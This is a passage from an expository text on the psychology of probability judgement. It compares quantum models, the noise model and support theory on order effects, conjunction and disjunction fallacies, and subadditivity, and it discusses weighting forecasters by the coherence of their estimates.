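People's answers depend on the order of the questions. The noise model and the Bayesian sampler don't predict this, because they treat each question as a separate look into memory. In a 1997 Gallup poll that Costello and Watts describe, Al Gore was rated honest and trustworthy by 76% of the people who were asked about him first, but by only 66% of those who had just been asked the same question about Bill Clinton.

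Quantum models of judgement build this dependence on order into the rules for calculating probabilities. The rules come from quantum physics, but the models use only the mathematics and don't require quantum processes in the brain.

### Beliefs as directions

*A quantum theoretical explanation for probability judgment errors* (Busemeyer, Franco and colleagues, 2011) presents the main quantum model. It represents a person's beliefs as an arrow one unit long and each answer to a question as a direction, with "yes" and "no" to the same question at right angles. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's direction, which is cos²x if the angle between them is x. By Pythagoras's theorem, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1. When the person settles on an answer, the arrow turns to point in that answer's direction, and its new position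 determines the probabilities for the next question.

Suppose that after someone reads about Linda, their arrow is 30° from "feminist" and 75° from "bank teller", and that these two directions are 45° apart.

| Judgement | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Feminist | cos² 30° | 0.75 |
| Bank teller | cos² 75° | 0.07 |
| Feminist, then bank teller | 0.75 × cos² 45° | 0.375 |
| Bank teller, then feminist | 0.07 × cos² 45° | 0.03 |

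Someone who considers "feminist" first gives 0.375 to "feminist and bank teller" but only 0.07 to "bank teller", which is a conjunction fallacy. The arrow representing this person's beliefs is initially almost at right angles to "bank teller". Thinking of Linda as a feminist turns the arrow, so that it is only 45° from "bank teller".

Questions are incompatible if the order matters, as it does here, and compatible if it doesn't. For compatible questions, the model gives the same numbers as ordinary probability theory. Busemeyer and colleagues expect questions to be incompatible when people haven't encountered the two events together, or use different background knowledge to judge them. For example, judging whether Linda is a bank teller requires knowledge of graduates' careers, while judging whether she is a feminist requires knowledge of political activists.

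The model also needs a rule for which event people consider first. It assumes they start with the cause if one event causes the other, and with the more likely event otherwise. Costello and Watts (2016), in *A test of two models of probability judgment*, object that people can't know which event is more likely until they have judged both, and for incompatible questions those judgements also depend on the order.

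### The prediction for the addition score

Suppose a person considers A before B in every compound question. "A or B" is true if A is true, or if A is false and B is true, so

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(not A, then B).

Putting this into the addition score gives

P(A) + P(B) − P(A, then B) − P(A or B)

= P(B) − [P(A, then B) + P(not A, then B)].

The bracket is the probability of B after the person has considered A. The score therefore equals the order effect δ, which is the change that considering A makes to the estimate for B, with its sign reversed. In the example, the bracket is 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5, so δ = 0.07 − 0.5 = −0.43.

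The expansion identity for A holds exactly because the person considers A first in all of its terms. The one for B is off by −δ, which is 0.43 in the example. If the person starts with B instead, the identity for B holds exactly and the one for A is off. The table compares these predictions with the averages, in points, from the second weather experiment.

| Sum | Compatible | A first | B first | Observed |
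|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition score | 0 | δ | δ′ | −4 |
| Expansion identity for A | 0 | 0 | −δ′ | 27 |
| Expansion identity for B | 0 | −δ | 0 | 26 |

In each of the model's three cases, the three sums add up to zero, so their averages should too, however much people differ in their order effects or in which event they consider first. But the observed averages add up to 49 points.

This result assumes that a person always considers a pair of events in the same order, but the model can't always work that way. If A is the more likely event and always comes first, the estimate for "A or B" is P(A) plus a non-negative amount, so it can't be lower than the estimate for either event. This would rule out the disjunction fallacy for events with no causal link, yet that fallacy is one of the errors that Busemeyer and colleagues set out to explain.

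One remedy is to start with the more likely answer each time, even if that answer is a "no". To judge "feminist or bank teller", the person works out the probability of "neither", starting from "not a bank teller" (0.93) because it is more likely than "not a feminist" (0.25). The estimate for "or" is then 1 − 0.93 × 0.5, or 0.53. This is a disjunction fallacy, because "feminist" got 0.75, and the addition score shrinks from −0.43 to −0.09. With only two dimensions, as in the example, the score is always

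(1 − c)[P(A) + P(B) − 1],

where c is the squared cosine of the angle between A and B. The noise model with extra noise gives a formula of the same form, so here too the average should be near zero for a balanced mixture of pairs.

So a near-zero average addition score doesn't rule out every quantum model. The expansion identities are harder to explain with such a model. Under the same rule, both should hold exactly for two events that are equally likely and have probabilities above one half. Windy and cold days in Ireland nearly meet these conditions, with average estimates of 72 and 74 in the first weather experiment. In the second experiment, the expansion identities for that pair were off by 26 and 29 points.

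### Four experiments

Costello and colleagues tested the quantum model against the noise model in 2018. They began with the two weather experiments, reasoning that weather questions should be compatible because people know the combinations well and judge them all from the same kind of knowledge. For 8 of the 12 pairs in the first experiment, more than half of the participants committed the conjunction fallacy.

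To check whether the events were compatible, they compared the "and" estimates of people who thought A more likely with those of people who thought B more likely, because under the quantum rule these groups consider the events in opposite orders. The estimates differed significantly only for sunny and sleety, the pair with the lowest fallacy rate (37%). They call this test indirect, and it is also insensitive because the groups are small.

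For each of nine pairs in the second weather experiment, they calculated five of the sums that deviate from zero in the noise model. The quantum model requires certain sums to have opposite signs or to be zero, but all 45 averages were significantly above zero.

Each pair's addition score is the difference between two of the sums. The nine scores range from about −11 to 6 points. All three pairs that include "sunny" score −7 or lower, as the "sunny" pairs did on average in the first experiment. Neither the noise model nor the quantum model explains why that word matters. The inconsistency in this experiment's overall averages probably comes from one average for windy and cold, which appears as 56 points although the other sums for that pair imply 28.

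The other two experiments used causes and effects, for which the quantum model fixes the order. In one, 19 students judged five pairs of future events. The addition scores below are calculated from the published averages of the other sums. All figures are in points.

| Possible cause | Possible effect | Addition score | Expansion error for the cause | Expansion error for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
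| Cigarette tax rises | Smoking falls | −1 | 32 | 31 |
| Greenhouse gas emissions rise | Climate change affects Ireland | 4 | 22 | 32 |
| Dublin bus fares rise | Passenger numbers rise | 9 | 31 | 39 |
| Germany reach the 2016 European final | Germany reach the 2018 World Cup final | 2 | 39 | 40 |
| Kilkenny win the 2015 hurling final | Kilkenny win the 2016 final | 13 | 31 | 36 |
| Quantum prediction | | δ | 0 | −δ |

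The model predicts errors of zero for the causes, but they are nearly as large as those for the effects. The model also ties the addition score to the last column. The error of 39 points for bus passengers implies an addition score of −39, but the actual score was 9.

Costello and colleagues also compared how often students committed the conjunction fallacy relative to the cause and to the effect. Under the quantum model, people can judge "A and B" more probable than the effect but, apart from occasional random errors, not more probable than the cause. The students judged it more probable than the cause 34% of the time and more probable than the effect 30% of the time.

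In the last experiment, people recruited online ranked statements about six scenarios. In one, a 60-year-old electrician might recently have won $10 million in a lottery (the cause) and might retire within five years (the effect). To catch careless participants, the researchers asked how likely a man in a coma with two broken legs was to go skiing that weekend, and they excluded the 15 of 100 who didn't answer zero. The rest ranked "A and B" above the cause 18% of the time and above the effect 13% of the time. When participants rated the cause as strong, both figures were 17%. Inattention could produce some fallacies at these low rates, but it doesn't explain why they were no rarer for the cause, where the model rules them out, than for the effect.

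### The question-order equality

The quantum model does better with surveys that ask two yes-or-no questions in both orders. Here the probabilities are the chances that a person answers "yes" or "no", not estimates that the person reports. The model predicts that

P(yes to both) + P(no to both)

will be the same whichever question comes first. In other words, order can change how many people say "yes" to each question, but not how many give the same answer to both.

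The reason is easiest to see in two dimensions. Once somebody has answered the first question, the arrow points along that answer, and the matching answer to the second question is always at the same angle. The chance of a match is therefore the same after a "yes" or a "no", whichever question came first. If the angle is 45°, that chance is 0.5. The equality also holds in more dimensions. For Clinton and Gore, its two sides differed by only 0.3 percentage points, even though changing the order moved Gore's rating by 10 points.

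In 2014 Zheng Wang and colleagues tested the equality on 72 datasets, nearly all from national surveys in the United States. When reversing the questions raised the share of people who said "yes" to both, the share who said "no" to both tended to fall by the same amount, and vice versa (correlation −0.82). They also ran a stricter analysis on 66 Pew Research Center surveys that they had not picked for their order effects. Order effects were significant (p = 0.0004), but departures from the equality were not (p = 0.46). A non-significant result is weak evidence that the equality holds exactly, but the surveys were large enough to detect order effects.

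The prediction has no adjustable parameters, which makes it the strongest evidence for the quantum approach. But according to Costello and Watts, David Kellen and colleagues showed in 2017 that some models in which people tend to repeat their previous choice also predict the equality.

Costello and Watts derive it from the noise model by adding priming. The cases that a person has just counted as "yes" for B are still active in memory, so some of them enter the sample for A. If s is the chance that this happens, the average answer to A changes by

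s × P(B) × [P(A given B) − P(A)].

Judging B first therefore raises the answer to A if the two tend to go together and lowers it if they don't. Order changes "yes to both" in proportion to P(B) − P(A) and "no to both" in proportion to P(not B) − P(not A). These changes are equal and opposite, so the equality holds.

This account predicts the direction of an order effect, whereas the quantum model has to estimate an angle from each observed effect. Costello and Watts found a correlation of 0.41 between predicted and actual order effects in Wang and colleagues' data, and 0.71 in the 17 surveys with the largest effects. Some of this correlation is automatic, because the predicted and actual effects are calculated from the same answers. The account also seems to fail for Clinton and Gore. People who trust a president are presumably more likely to trust the vice-president, so asking about Clinton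 first should have raised Gore's rating, but it lowered it.

James Yearsley and Jennifer Trueblood found a version of the equality in people's probability estimates too, when they asked about candidates in the 2016 US primaries. They also found conjunction fallacies in average estimates above 50%. Extra noise can't produce these, because it pulls estimates above 50% down. Costello and Watts reply that order effects may have lowered the estimates for the single events, and note that people with larger order effects committed more fallacies. They thereby concede that the noise model needs order effects to explain some fallacies.

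### Adding a response stage

Busemeyer and colleagues used the quantum model to explain the conjunction fallacy in probability judgements. Quantum theorists could say that the model covers only choices and so doesn't apply to the addition score, but they would then have to give up that explanation, which was much of the model's original purpose.

In *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024) accept that the 2011 model can't explain some violations of probability theory's identities. They separate what a person believes from the number the person reports. In their "quantum sequential sampler", beliefs follow quantum rules, with an adjustable degree of compatibility. The person then gathers samples one at a time before answering, and the number of samples depends on the evidence so far and on conditions such as time pressure.

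To test it, they collected 78 judgements from each participant about three events and their combinations. *Quantum Sequential Sampler*, a 2023 conference paper by the same researchers, reports that the model predicted both the judgements and the violations of probability theory.

In its simplest form, such a response stage turns every believed probability p into an average answer of kp + e, where k and e are the same for all questions. The addition score is then kδ, and the expansion errors are e for the event considered first and e − kδ for the other. If the questions are compatible, δ is zero, and the score and errors equal the noise model's predictions, which roughly match the weather data.

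Huang and colleagues think weather questions are more likely to follow ordinary probability theory, because people know the weather well. If so, the quantum part of their model explains nothing about these questions, and the frequent fallacies in the weather experiments must come from the response stage. Costello and Watts had already objected that a quantum model with an added pull towards one half uses two mechanisms where random error alone would be enough. That objection is persuasive for weather questions, but less so for order effects, where the noise model needs priming as a second mechanism.

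For incompatible questions, this simple response stage gives a testable prediction. When the addition score is positive, the expansion error for the event considered second should be smaller than the error for the other event by the size of the score, and when the score is negative it should be larger by that amount. In the experiment with 19 students, the difference went the other way for all five pairs of causes and effects. With Dublin buses, for example, the score was 9, so the error for passenger numbers should have been 9 points lower than the error for fares, but it was 8 points higher. Most of these differences are small for a group of this size, so the result is only suggestive.

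Huang and colleagues also found that people overestimate probabilities in general, which could make the estimates for A and "not A" add up to more than 1. An overestimate of the same size on every question would affect the addition score and the expansion identities just as noise does. An experimenter can distinguish the overestimate from noise by also asking about "not A", because noise that pulls estimates symmetrically towards one half leaves those for A and "not A" adding up to 1.

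## Mutually exclusive events and the effect of listing the parts

For a statement and its opposite, or any other two events that cannot both happen, the addition identity reduces to

P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B).

Psychologists usually test this with three questions instead of four, because anyone who understands the events knows that the answer for "both" is zero. When judges use that knowledge, the accounts that otherwise predict an addition score of zero no longer do so. In the noise model, a judge who counted cases of "A and B" would report d on average, even though none exist. If the judge says zero instead, the estimates for A and B add up to d more than the estimate for "A or B". Averaging produces a similar surplus. With estimates of 0.2 and 0.3 and a w of 0.8, an averaging judge gives 0.28 to "A or B". This is 0.22 less than the sum, and the averaging rule would have given that 0.22 to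 "A and B".

Both accounts therefore predict subadditivity, where estimates for the parts sum to more than the estimate for the whole. The estimates of Beach and Peterson's participants came close to adding up, but later experimenters have mostly found large surpluses.

The best-known example comes from *Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler. Participants estimated an 18% probability that a death in the United States was due to cancer, 22% for a heart attack, and 33% for some other natural cause, which adds up to 73%. Other participants estimated a 58% probability that a death was due to any natural cause.

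### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler concluded that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence that the judge can bring to mind for it. The evidence may be a statistic, such as a homicide rate, or an impression, such as how much a student resembles a typical engineer. The judged probability that A is true rather than B, when exactly one of them is, is

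s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

The theory's other assumption concerns what happens to support when a description spells out its parts:

s(homicide) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance) + s(homicide by a stranger).

A detailed description may remind the judge of possibilities they had overlooked, or make familiar ones more vivid. The second inequality reflects later work by Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997). It means that even a full list can have less support than its items have when they are judged separately and their support is added together.

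Suppose a student majors in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and the judge has one unit of support for each. When asked about economics, the judge compares it with "some other subject". If that phrase brings to mind only half of the evidence for the other three, it has 1.5 units of support instead of 3, and the judge estimates the probability of economics as 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.4. The judge does the same for each subject, so the four estimates total 1.6.

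When the same judge estimates the probability of "not economics", that description has 1.5 units and its alternative has 1, so the answer is 0.6, and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. The judgements of any two complementary descriptions must sum to one, because the two fractions share a denominator and their numerators add up to it. The surplus appears only with three or more parts, when the judge lumps together a different set of alternatives for each question.

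Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, tested this with 115 people at Stanford. Participants read that a student was definitely majoring in one of those four subjects and had taken a certain course, and they estimated the probability of each major. The questionnaire scattered the questions about the same course and changed the student's first name each time, to avoid prompting people to make the four answers add up to 100%. Only 7 of the 115 had totals of 100% or less.

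The totals also depended on the course, averaging 2.18 for statistics but only 1.42 for modern physics. Probability theory allows new evidence to raise the chance of one major only if it lowers the chance of another, but support for one major can rise without support for another falling. A statistics course fits all four majors fairly well, and Koehler and colleagues suggest that someone who sees good evidence for psychology feels little need to consider the other majors one by one. To check this, they asked 46 other students how closely each course was related to each major, and used the ratings as measures of support. The ratings predicted the 16 average estimates with a correlation of 0.94 when neglect of the alternatives was assumed to grow with support for the major being judged, compared with 0.62 when it was assumed to be constant.

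The correlations make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is. Its typical error was 6.3 points, compared with 7.2 for the version with constant neglect, and it implies an estimate of 87% for economics and statistics, where people gave 66%. Support theory explains why the total rises when the evidence fits every option, but this version of it overstates the increase. Brenner and Koehler later proposed a more general model, in which each part contributes separately to the support for a description.

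Koehler and colleagues cite earlier studies that also found this surplus in doctors and options traders. The surplus was smaller when people estimated frequencies. In a second experiment with 170 students, those who judged how probable each major was for a student who had taken French literature gave a total of 1.57, while those who estimated the proportion of students with each major gave 1.11. The totals for statistics were higher, at 1.87 for probabilities and 1.61 for proportions.

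### The noise model's explanation

Costello and Watts explain subadditivity without any reference to descriptions. Split an event A into n exclusive parts. Each estimate contains the constant d, so on average the parts sum to

(1 − 2d)P(A) + nd,

while the estimate for A itself averages (1 − 2d)P(A) + d. The difference is

(n − 1)d.

The amount by which the summed estimates for the parts exceed the estimate for the whole grows with the number of parts and doesn't depend on how likely any of them is. If the parts cover every possibility, P(A) is 1 and their estimates add up to 1 + (n − 2)d. For two complementary events, n is 2 and the total is exactly 1.

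Costello and Watts count this as an advantage over support theory. They say that complementary estimates sum to one in support theory only because Tversky and Koehler added a special rule. The criticism is partly fair, because support theory's formula for judged probability guarantees the result without explaining it. But the noise model also builds the result in, by assuming that people are exactly as likely to miss a case as to wrongly count one.

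The causes of death fit the noise model if d is 0.075, because the model predicts a surplus of 2d for three parts and the surplus was 15 points. One example can't test the formula, because some value of d will match any surplus below 100 points. The weather estimates showed the surplus growing with n, but this is also a weak test, because the surplus for three parts must equal the sum of two two-part surpluses however people make their estimates.

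The more distinctive prediction is that the surplus stays the same when the events change. For four majors that cover every possibility, the total should be 1 + 2d whatever course the student took. The version of the noise model for conditional probabilities gives the same total, because misreading which students took the course doesn't change the fact that each of them has one major. These are the noise rates that the averages in the first experiment would require:

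| Course | Total for the four majors | Noise rate required |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.18 | 0.59 |
| Western civilisation | 1.96 | 0.48 |
| French literature | 1.61 | 0.31 |
| Modern physics | 1.42 | 0.21 |

The same people judged all four courses, so differences between individuals can't explain the range. Even if people misread some kinds of evidence more often than others, that wouldn't explain the total in the first row, because a noise rate must be below one half, which limits the total to 2.

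The second row is a problem for a different reason. With a noise rate of 0.48, estimates keep only 4% of the true differences between events, so the four averages should lie within 4 points of one another, but they ran from 37% for psychology to 60% for political science. People told the majors apart and still gave all of them high numbers, and random misreading can't produce both. The Bayesian sampler has the same formula for its averages, so it fails here too.

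These results don't rule out noise in the judgements. A pull towards one half would raise the total for any four-way split, and it may account for part of the surplus in every row. Even the physics course, which has little to do with any of the majors, produced a total of 1.42.

### Changing only the words

In the noise model, a judge counts cases of an event, and rewording the question doesn't change which cases belong to it. Support theory predicts that rewording the question should affect the judge's estimate even when the event stays the same.

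Koehler and colleagues tested this by varying how the alternative was described. They asked 151 students for the probability that Greg majors in economics "rather than another social science", and asked another 31 the same question with the other three subjects named. The totals averaged 1.63 across the six sets of evidence with the first wording and 1.43 with the second, and naming the subjects lowered the total in all six. This fits support theory, which predicts that naming the other subjects reminds people of them. The totals still exceeded one, so the subjects received less support when listed together than they did separately.

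Rottenstreich and Tversky changed the wording of the event itself. When the alternative was accidental death, people rated "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" as more probable than "homicide". They also rated a trial as more likely to end in "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than without a guilty verdict, although these are the same outcomes. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) reports that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted such an increase three times and found it twice.

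Other lists have the opposite effect. Hadjichristidis and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which students gave a higher probability to death from "a natural cause" than to death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". For their own study they recruited 162 first-year students in England and North Carolina. One of the eight items concerned Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that Sarah hates some types of pets. For others the question said "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". Averaged over the items, the estimates were:

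| Wording | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| No example | 56.2 |
| Typical example (tarantulas) | 57.3 |
| Untypical example (horses) | 44.6 |

The typical example made almost no difference, and the untypical one lowered the estimate by nearly 12 points. That drop also rules out adjusting the noise model by assuming that longer questions are harder to judge and so add noise. Extra noise pulls estimates towards 50, so if it is about the same for every item, it can't move an average from 56 to 45.

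For a memory test, two more groups studied a list of words that included the examples. They then judged the plain version, and both groups' estimates averaged about 55. Having horses in mind did not lower the estimate unless the question mentioned them. This counts against the idea that lists work only by bringing possibilities to mind. However, the study used few items (one of the eight was dropped), and the comparisons were weaker when the researchers treated the items, instead of the students, as the sample.

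Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found the same pattern, with no effect from typical examples and lower estimates after untypical ones. They propose that people interpret a category narrowly. On this view, people asked about "a disease" as a cause of death think of the common fatal diseases. People asked about "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" think mostly about the three listed, which replace stronger candidates instead of adding to them. An untypical example should therefore raise the estimate if it has more support than the examples it displaces, and they found this as well. In support theory, a list can add support but never remove it, so the theory can't explain the drops as it stands. A sampling account could explain them more easily, since the wording of the question may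 affect which few cases a judge draws from memory.

The choice of examples affects estimates even when all the examples are equally typical. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai asked some participants how probable it was that an Italian businessman would travel the next month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city". They asked others the same question about "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city". In four experiments with 1,115 people, the more varied lists got higher estimates overall. Cities from three regions may remind people of more parts of Europe than cities from one region do.

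A list can make a broader statement seem less likely than one of its parts. In a 1999 study by Rottenstreich, Lyle Brenner and Sanjay Sood, "Linda is a journalist" had more support than "Linda is a journalist or a realtor". Adding the second job should have raised the estimate by that job's probability, or at least not lowered it. The effect disappeared when the question was about a randomly selected American. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people add when they think about frequencies and average when they think about resemblance. Averaging would lower the estimate for Linda because a realtor resembles her less than a journalist does. If this explanation is right, averaging may describe judgements of people like Linda better than judgements of the weather.

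### How many categories are on the list

In the experiments so far, people judged one event at a time. Forecasters and risk analysts often divide 100% among a list of categories instead. The total is then always correct, but the choice of categories can still affect the answers. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen reported in 2005 that people's answers lean towards an equal share for every category. An event therefore gets a lower probability if the remaining possibilities are listed as several categories than if they are listed as one. Fox and Clemen attribute this bias to people starting from equal shares and adjusting too little. It was smaller among people who knew the subject better, although experts in decision analysis also showed it.

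Noise can produce this effect. A noisy judge's estimates are pulled towards one half, not towards equal shares, but if the judge then scales them to sum to one, each becomes

[(1 − 2d)P + d] / [1 + (n − 2)d],

which is pulled towards 1/n. Take an event with an underlying probability of 0.7 and a d of 0.1. If everything else is a single category, the judge gives the event 0.66. If everything else is three equally likely categories, the judge gives it 0.55. Better knowledge would shrink the bias if it means fewer misreadings. Fox and Clemen's result therefore doesn't decide between noise and adjustment from equal shares, unlike the experiments in which only the description of one event changed.

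### When a statement and its opposite don't sum to one

The identity requires the probabilities of A and "not A" to total exactly one, and both support theory and the noise model predict this total. Tversky and Koehler's review found that people's estimates for such pairs do total one on average. Paul Windschitl questions what this means in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* (2000). He suggests that asking for a number between 0 and 100 prompts people to divide the scale between two options, which draws their attention to the second one and makes them weigh both evenly. They may not do this when they simply feel fairly sure or unsure of something.

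Even with a numerical scale the total often falls short. Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz (1999) found totals below one for pairs of complementary descriptions that each had little support. The support theory formula can't give such a total, however weak the evidence, because it only compares one side with the other. According to Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, most studies of complementary pairs have found totals below one. (Mandel calls these totals subadditive, reversing the usual sense of the word in this literature.)

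Mandel's own participants were 43 trainees at the Canadian Forces School for Military Intelligence. They imagined a game show with eight mystery guests, each from one of two equally large groups, A and B. For one guest, they learned that the person had an attribute shared by 42% of Group A and 2% of Group B. The probability that this guest came from Group A is 0.42/0.44, or about 95%, which leaves about 5% for Group B. A common mistake, called the inverse fallacy, is to answer 42% and 2%, which add up to 44%. This mistake would give a total below 100% in half of the problems and above 100% in the other half.

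| Total for the two groups | Before instruction | After instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where the mistake gives less than one | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Problems where the mistake gives more than one | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| All problems | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The first column is hard to explain with the noise model. The model can produce a total below one if people miss cases more often than they wrongly count them, but the shortfall should then be the same in every problem, and here it was 17 points in one half and 1 point in the other. The mistake doesn't fully explain the figures either. Had everyone made it, the totals would have averaged 0.62 and 1.38, so people either made it only some of the time or corrected for it, and they corrected much better when the total would have been too high. Totals above one may be easier to notice than totals below it, though Mandel didn't test this.

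The lesson taught trainees to turn percentages into counts of people, draw the counts as a branching tree, and pick out the relevant branches. It also taught them that the probabilities of two complementary hypotheses must sum to one. The share of trainees whose answers summed to one on all eight problems rose from 54% to 83%, excluding three who had mostly answered fifty-fifty at first. The improvement can't be traced to one part of the lesson, and practice is also a possible cause because no group took both tests without instruction. More senior trainees were no more accurate than junior ones.

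Mandel thinks even the first figure is higher than it would be in ordinary work, because the two questions about each guest came one after the other. Earlier studies had found that people are less likely to give estimates that add up to one when unrelated questions separate the two questions.

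## Using violations to grade and correct forecasters

An organisation can calculate addition scores as soon as it has the forecasts, but it can't grade a forecast about next year's election until the election is over. If violations predict errors, the organisation could use them to decide whose forecasts to trust, and how to adjust those forecasts, before the outcome is known.

### Moving estimates to the nearest coherent set

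The usual way to adjust a judge's estimates is to replace them with the closest coherent set, the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. The square root of that sum is the judge's distance from coherence. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, trace the method to Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi (2006) and to Joel Predd and colleagues (2008).

If four estimates violate only the addition identity, this is the adjustment from the accuracy argument, which moves each estimate by a quarter of the addition score. The distance between the original and adjusted estimates is then half the size of the score, or 0.10 for the judge who gave 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The adjustment reduces the total squared error by the square of that distance, whether or not A and B occur.

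The distance also reflects errors that the addition score misses. The judge who gave 0.3, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7 had an addition score of zero but committed both fallacies. The closest coherent set is 0.35, 0.75, 0.35 and 0.75, which is also 0.10 away. Three answers are sometimes enough to reveal a problem. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) points out that P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(warm and rainy) can't exceed 1, even if nobody asks about "warm or rainy". Estimates of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 break this limit because they give 1.1.

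The guaranteed improvement is small. In the first weather experiment, the addition scores had a standard deviation of 27 points, so balancing everyone's answers would reduce squared error by about 0.005 per answer on average. For comparison, always answering 50% gives a squared error of 0.25 per answer. A larger gain has to come from using the distance to decide which judges to rely on.

### Weighting judges by their distance

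Researchers have used several rules to turn distances into weights for averaging a group's answers. Each rule has a setting, t, that controls how much incoherence lowers a judge's weight. The table shows the weights for three judges whose distances are 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

| Weight | t | Distance 0 | Distance 0.1 | Distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e to the power −t × distance | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
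| | 10 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| (1 − distance/largest distance) to the power t | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| | 10 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| (1/rank) to the power t | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| | 10 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |

The rank rule comes from *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan, Budescu and colleagues, 2019), which tested correction and weighting on both direct estimates and estimates derived from people's comparisons of two events. The rule based on the largest distance comes from *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Christopher Karvetski and colleagues, 2013), which reported that correction and weighting together improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average.

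One of their studies tested 58 psychology students on 60 general-knowledge topics. For each topic, the students gave the probability that one statement was true (for example, that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon), that it was false, that a rival statement was true (that Buzz Aldrin was), and that one or the other was true. The two statements can't both be true, so P(A) + P(B) should equal P(A or B). If a student answers 0.7 for Armstrong, 0.4 for Aldrin and 0.8 for "either", the first two add up to 0.3 too much. The correction moves each number by 0.1, to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, which is a distance of 0.17 from the student's original answers.

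Collins and colleagues reanalysed these answers to find out how much weighting improves on correction alone. They corrected everyone's estimates first, then formed 1,000 random groups of every size up to 100 and compared weighted with unweighted averages. Weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4%.

That figure makes the method look better than it is. It is the best result from hundreds of combinations of rule, severity and group size. The groups of 100 came from only 28 or 30 different students, so severe weighting came close to picking the most coherent student on each topic. The benchmark, an unweighted average, was also weak. Every statement was either true or false, and Collins and colleagues measured error as plain distance from the truth. On that measure, an unweighted average does no better than its members do on average. With squared error, simple averaging would have reduced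 the error too.

Still, the improvement was consistent. Half of the students saw the four statements about a topic one after another, and the rest went through all the other topics before returning to it. Weighting beat the unweighted average in all 1,000 simulated groups once they had 11 members when the questions were spaced out, or 27 when they were together.

Collins and colleagues explain why coherence is a better sign of knowledge when related questions are spaced apart. A student who knows that Armstrong was first will answer 1, 0 and 1 however far apart the questions are, and so will be coherent without trying. To be coherent, a student who is guessing has to remember a number from about 60 questions earlier. When the questions come together, the guesser can make the numbers add up, so coherence is a weaker sign of knowledge. Mandel's trainees needed the questions together, because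 their lesson was meant to make the judgements themselves coherent.

On this explanation, a student's coherence about the moon landing shows that they know about the moon landing and little else. To test this, Collins and colleagues weighted each student by their coherence on the other 59 topics. This helped slightly when the questions were spaced and hardly at all when they were grouped.

Coherence on one question predicted accuracy on another more strongly in experiments by Charley Wu and colleagues, in which 2,858 people calculated probabilities about two species of turtle. The participants received all the percentages they needed, so anyone who applied Bayes' theorem correctly would be both coherent and accurate. Weighting by coherence reduced the error by up to 38.0%. Forecasting usually requires knowledge of the world as well as correct calculation, so the turtle result probably overstates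 how much weighting can improve forecasts. But according to Collins and colleagues, earlier studies found that weighting improved group forecasts of sports, the economy and American presidential elections.

### Coherent answers that are wrong

Four people in the turtle experiments answered 50% to every question, which made their answers coherent by accident. Severe weighting therefore gave them great influence in any group that included them. Larger groups were more likely to include one of them, and accuracy in one condition was slightly worse with 100 judges than with 25.

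Whether a test detects people who answer 0.5 to everything depends on the questions. Answering 0.5 for Armstrong, Aldrin and "either" violates P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) by 0.5, but answering 0.5 for a statement and its opposite violates nothing. Karvetski and colleagues got better results when they left out the check on opposites. The four-question addition identity also misses these people, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5. A coherence test used to weight forecasters should therefore include pairs of events that exclude each other.

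Confident mistakes are harder to catch. A student who is certain that Aldrin was first answers 0, 1 and 1. These answers are as coherent as the right ones, so they get the same weight. Collins and colleagues suggest asking people the same questions again, because a guesser's answers will change, but someone who is sure of a falsehood will repeat it.

### Whether coherent people are more accurate

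Early studies found little sign that coherent people are more accurate on questions not used to measure their coherence, as they should be if coherence were a general skill that made people accurate. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) describes one study in which 125 professional economists judged risks connected with prostate cancer. The correlation between coherence and accuracy was −0.06. In another, doctors with more expertise were more accurate but not more coherent.

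A study of 35 students who forecast snooker matches found positive correlations between coherence and accuracy, ranging from 0.22 to 0.39 across three measures of coherence. But the researchers scored coherence and accuracy on the same answers. Perfectly accurate answers have to be coherent, so the two scores can be related even when the forecasters know nothing about the matches. Zhu and colleagues simulated people who answered at random and got correlations of 0.19 and 0.24 on two of the three measures.

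Collins and colleagues point to a different flaw in some early work. Researchers squared people's errors when measuring accuracy but averaged signed errors when measuring coherence, so positive and negative violations cancelled out.

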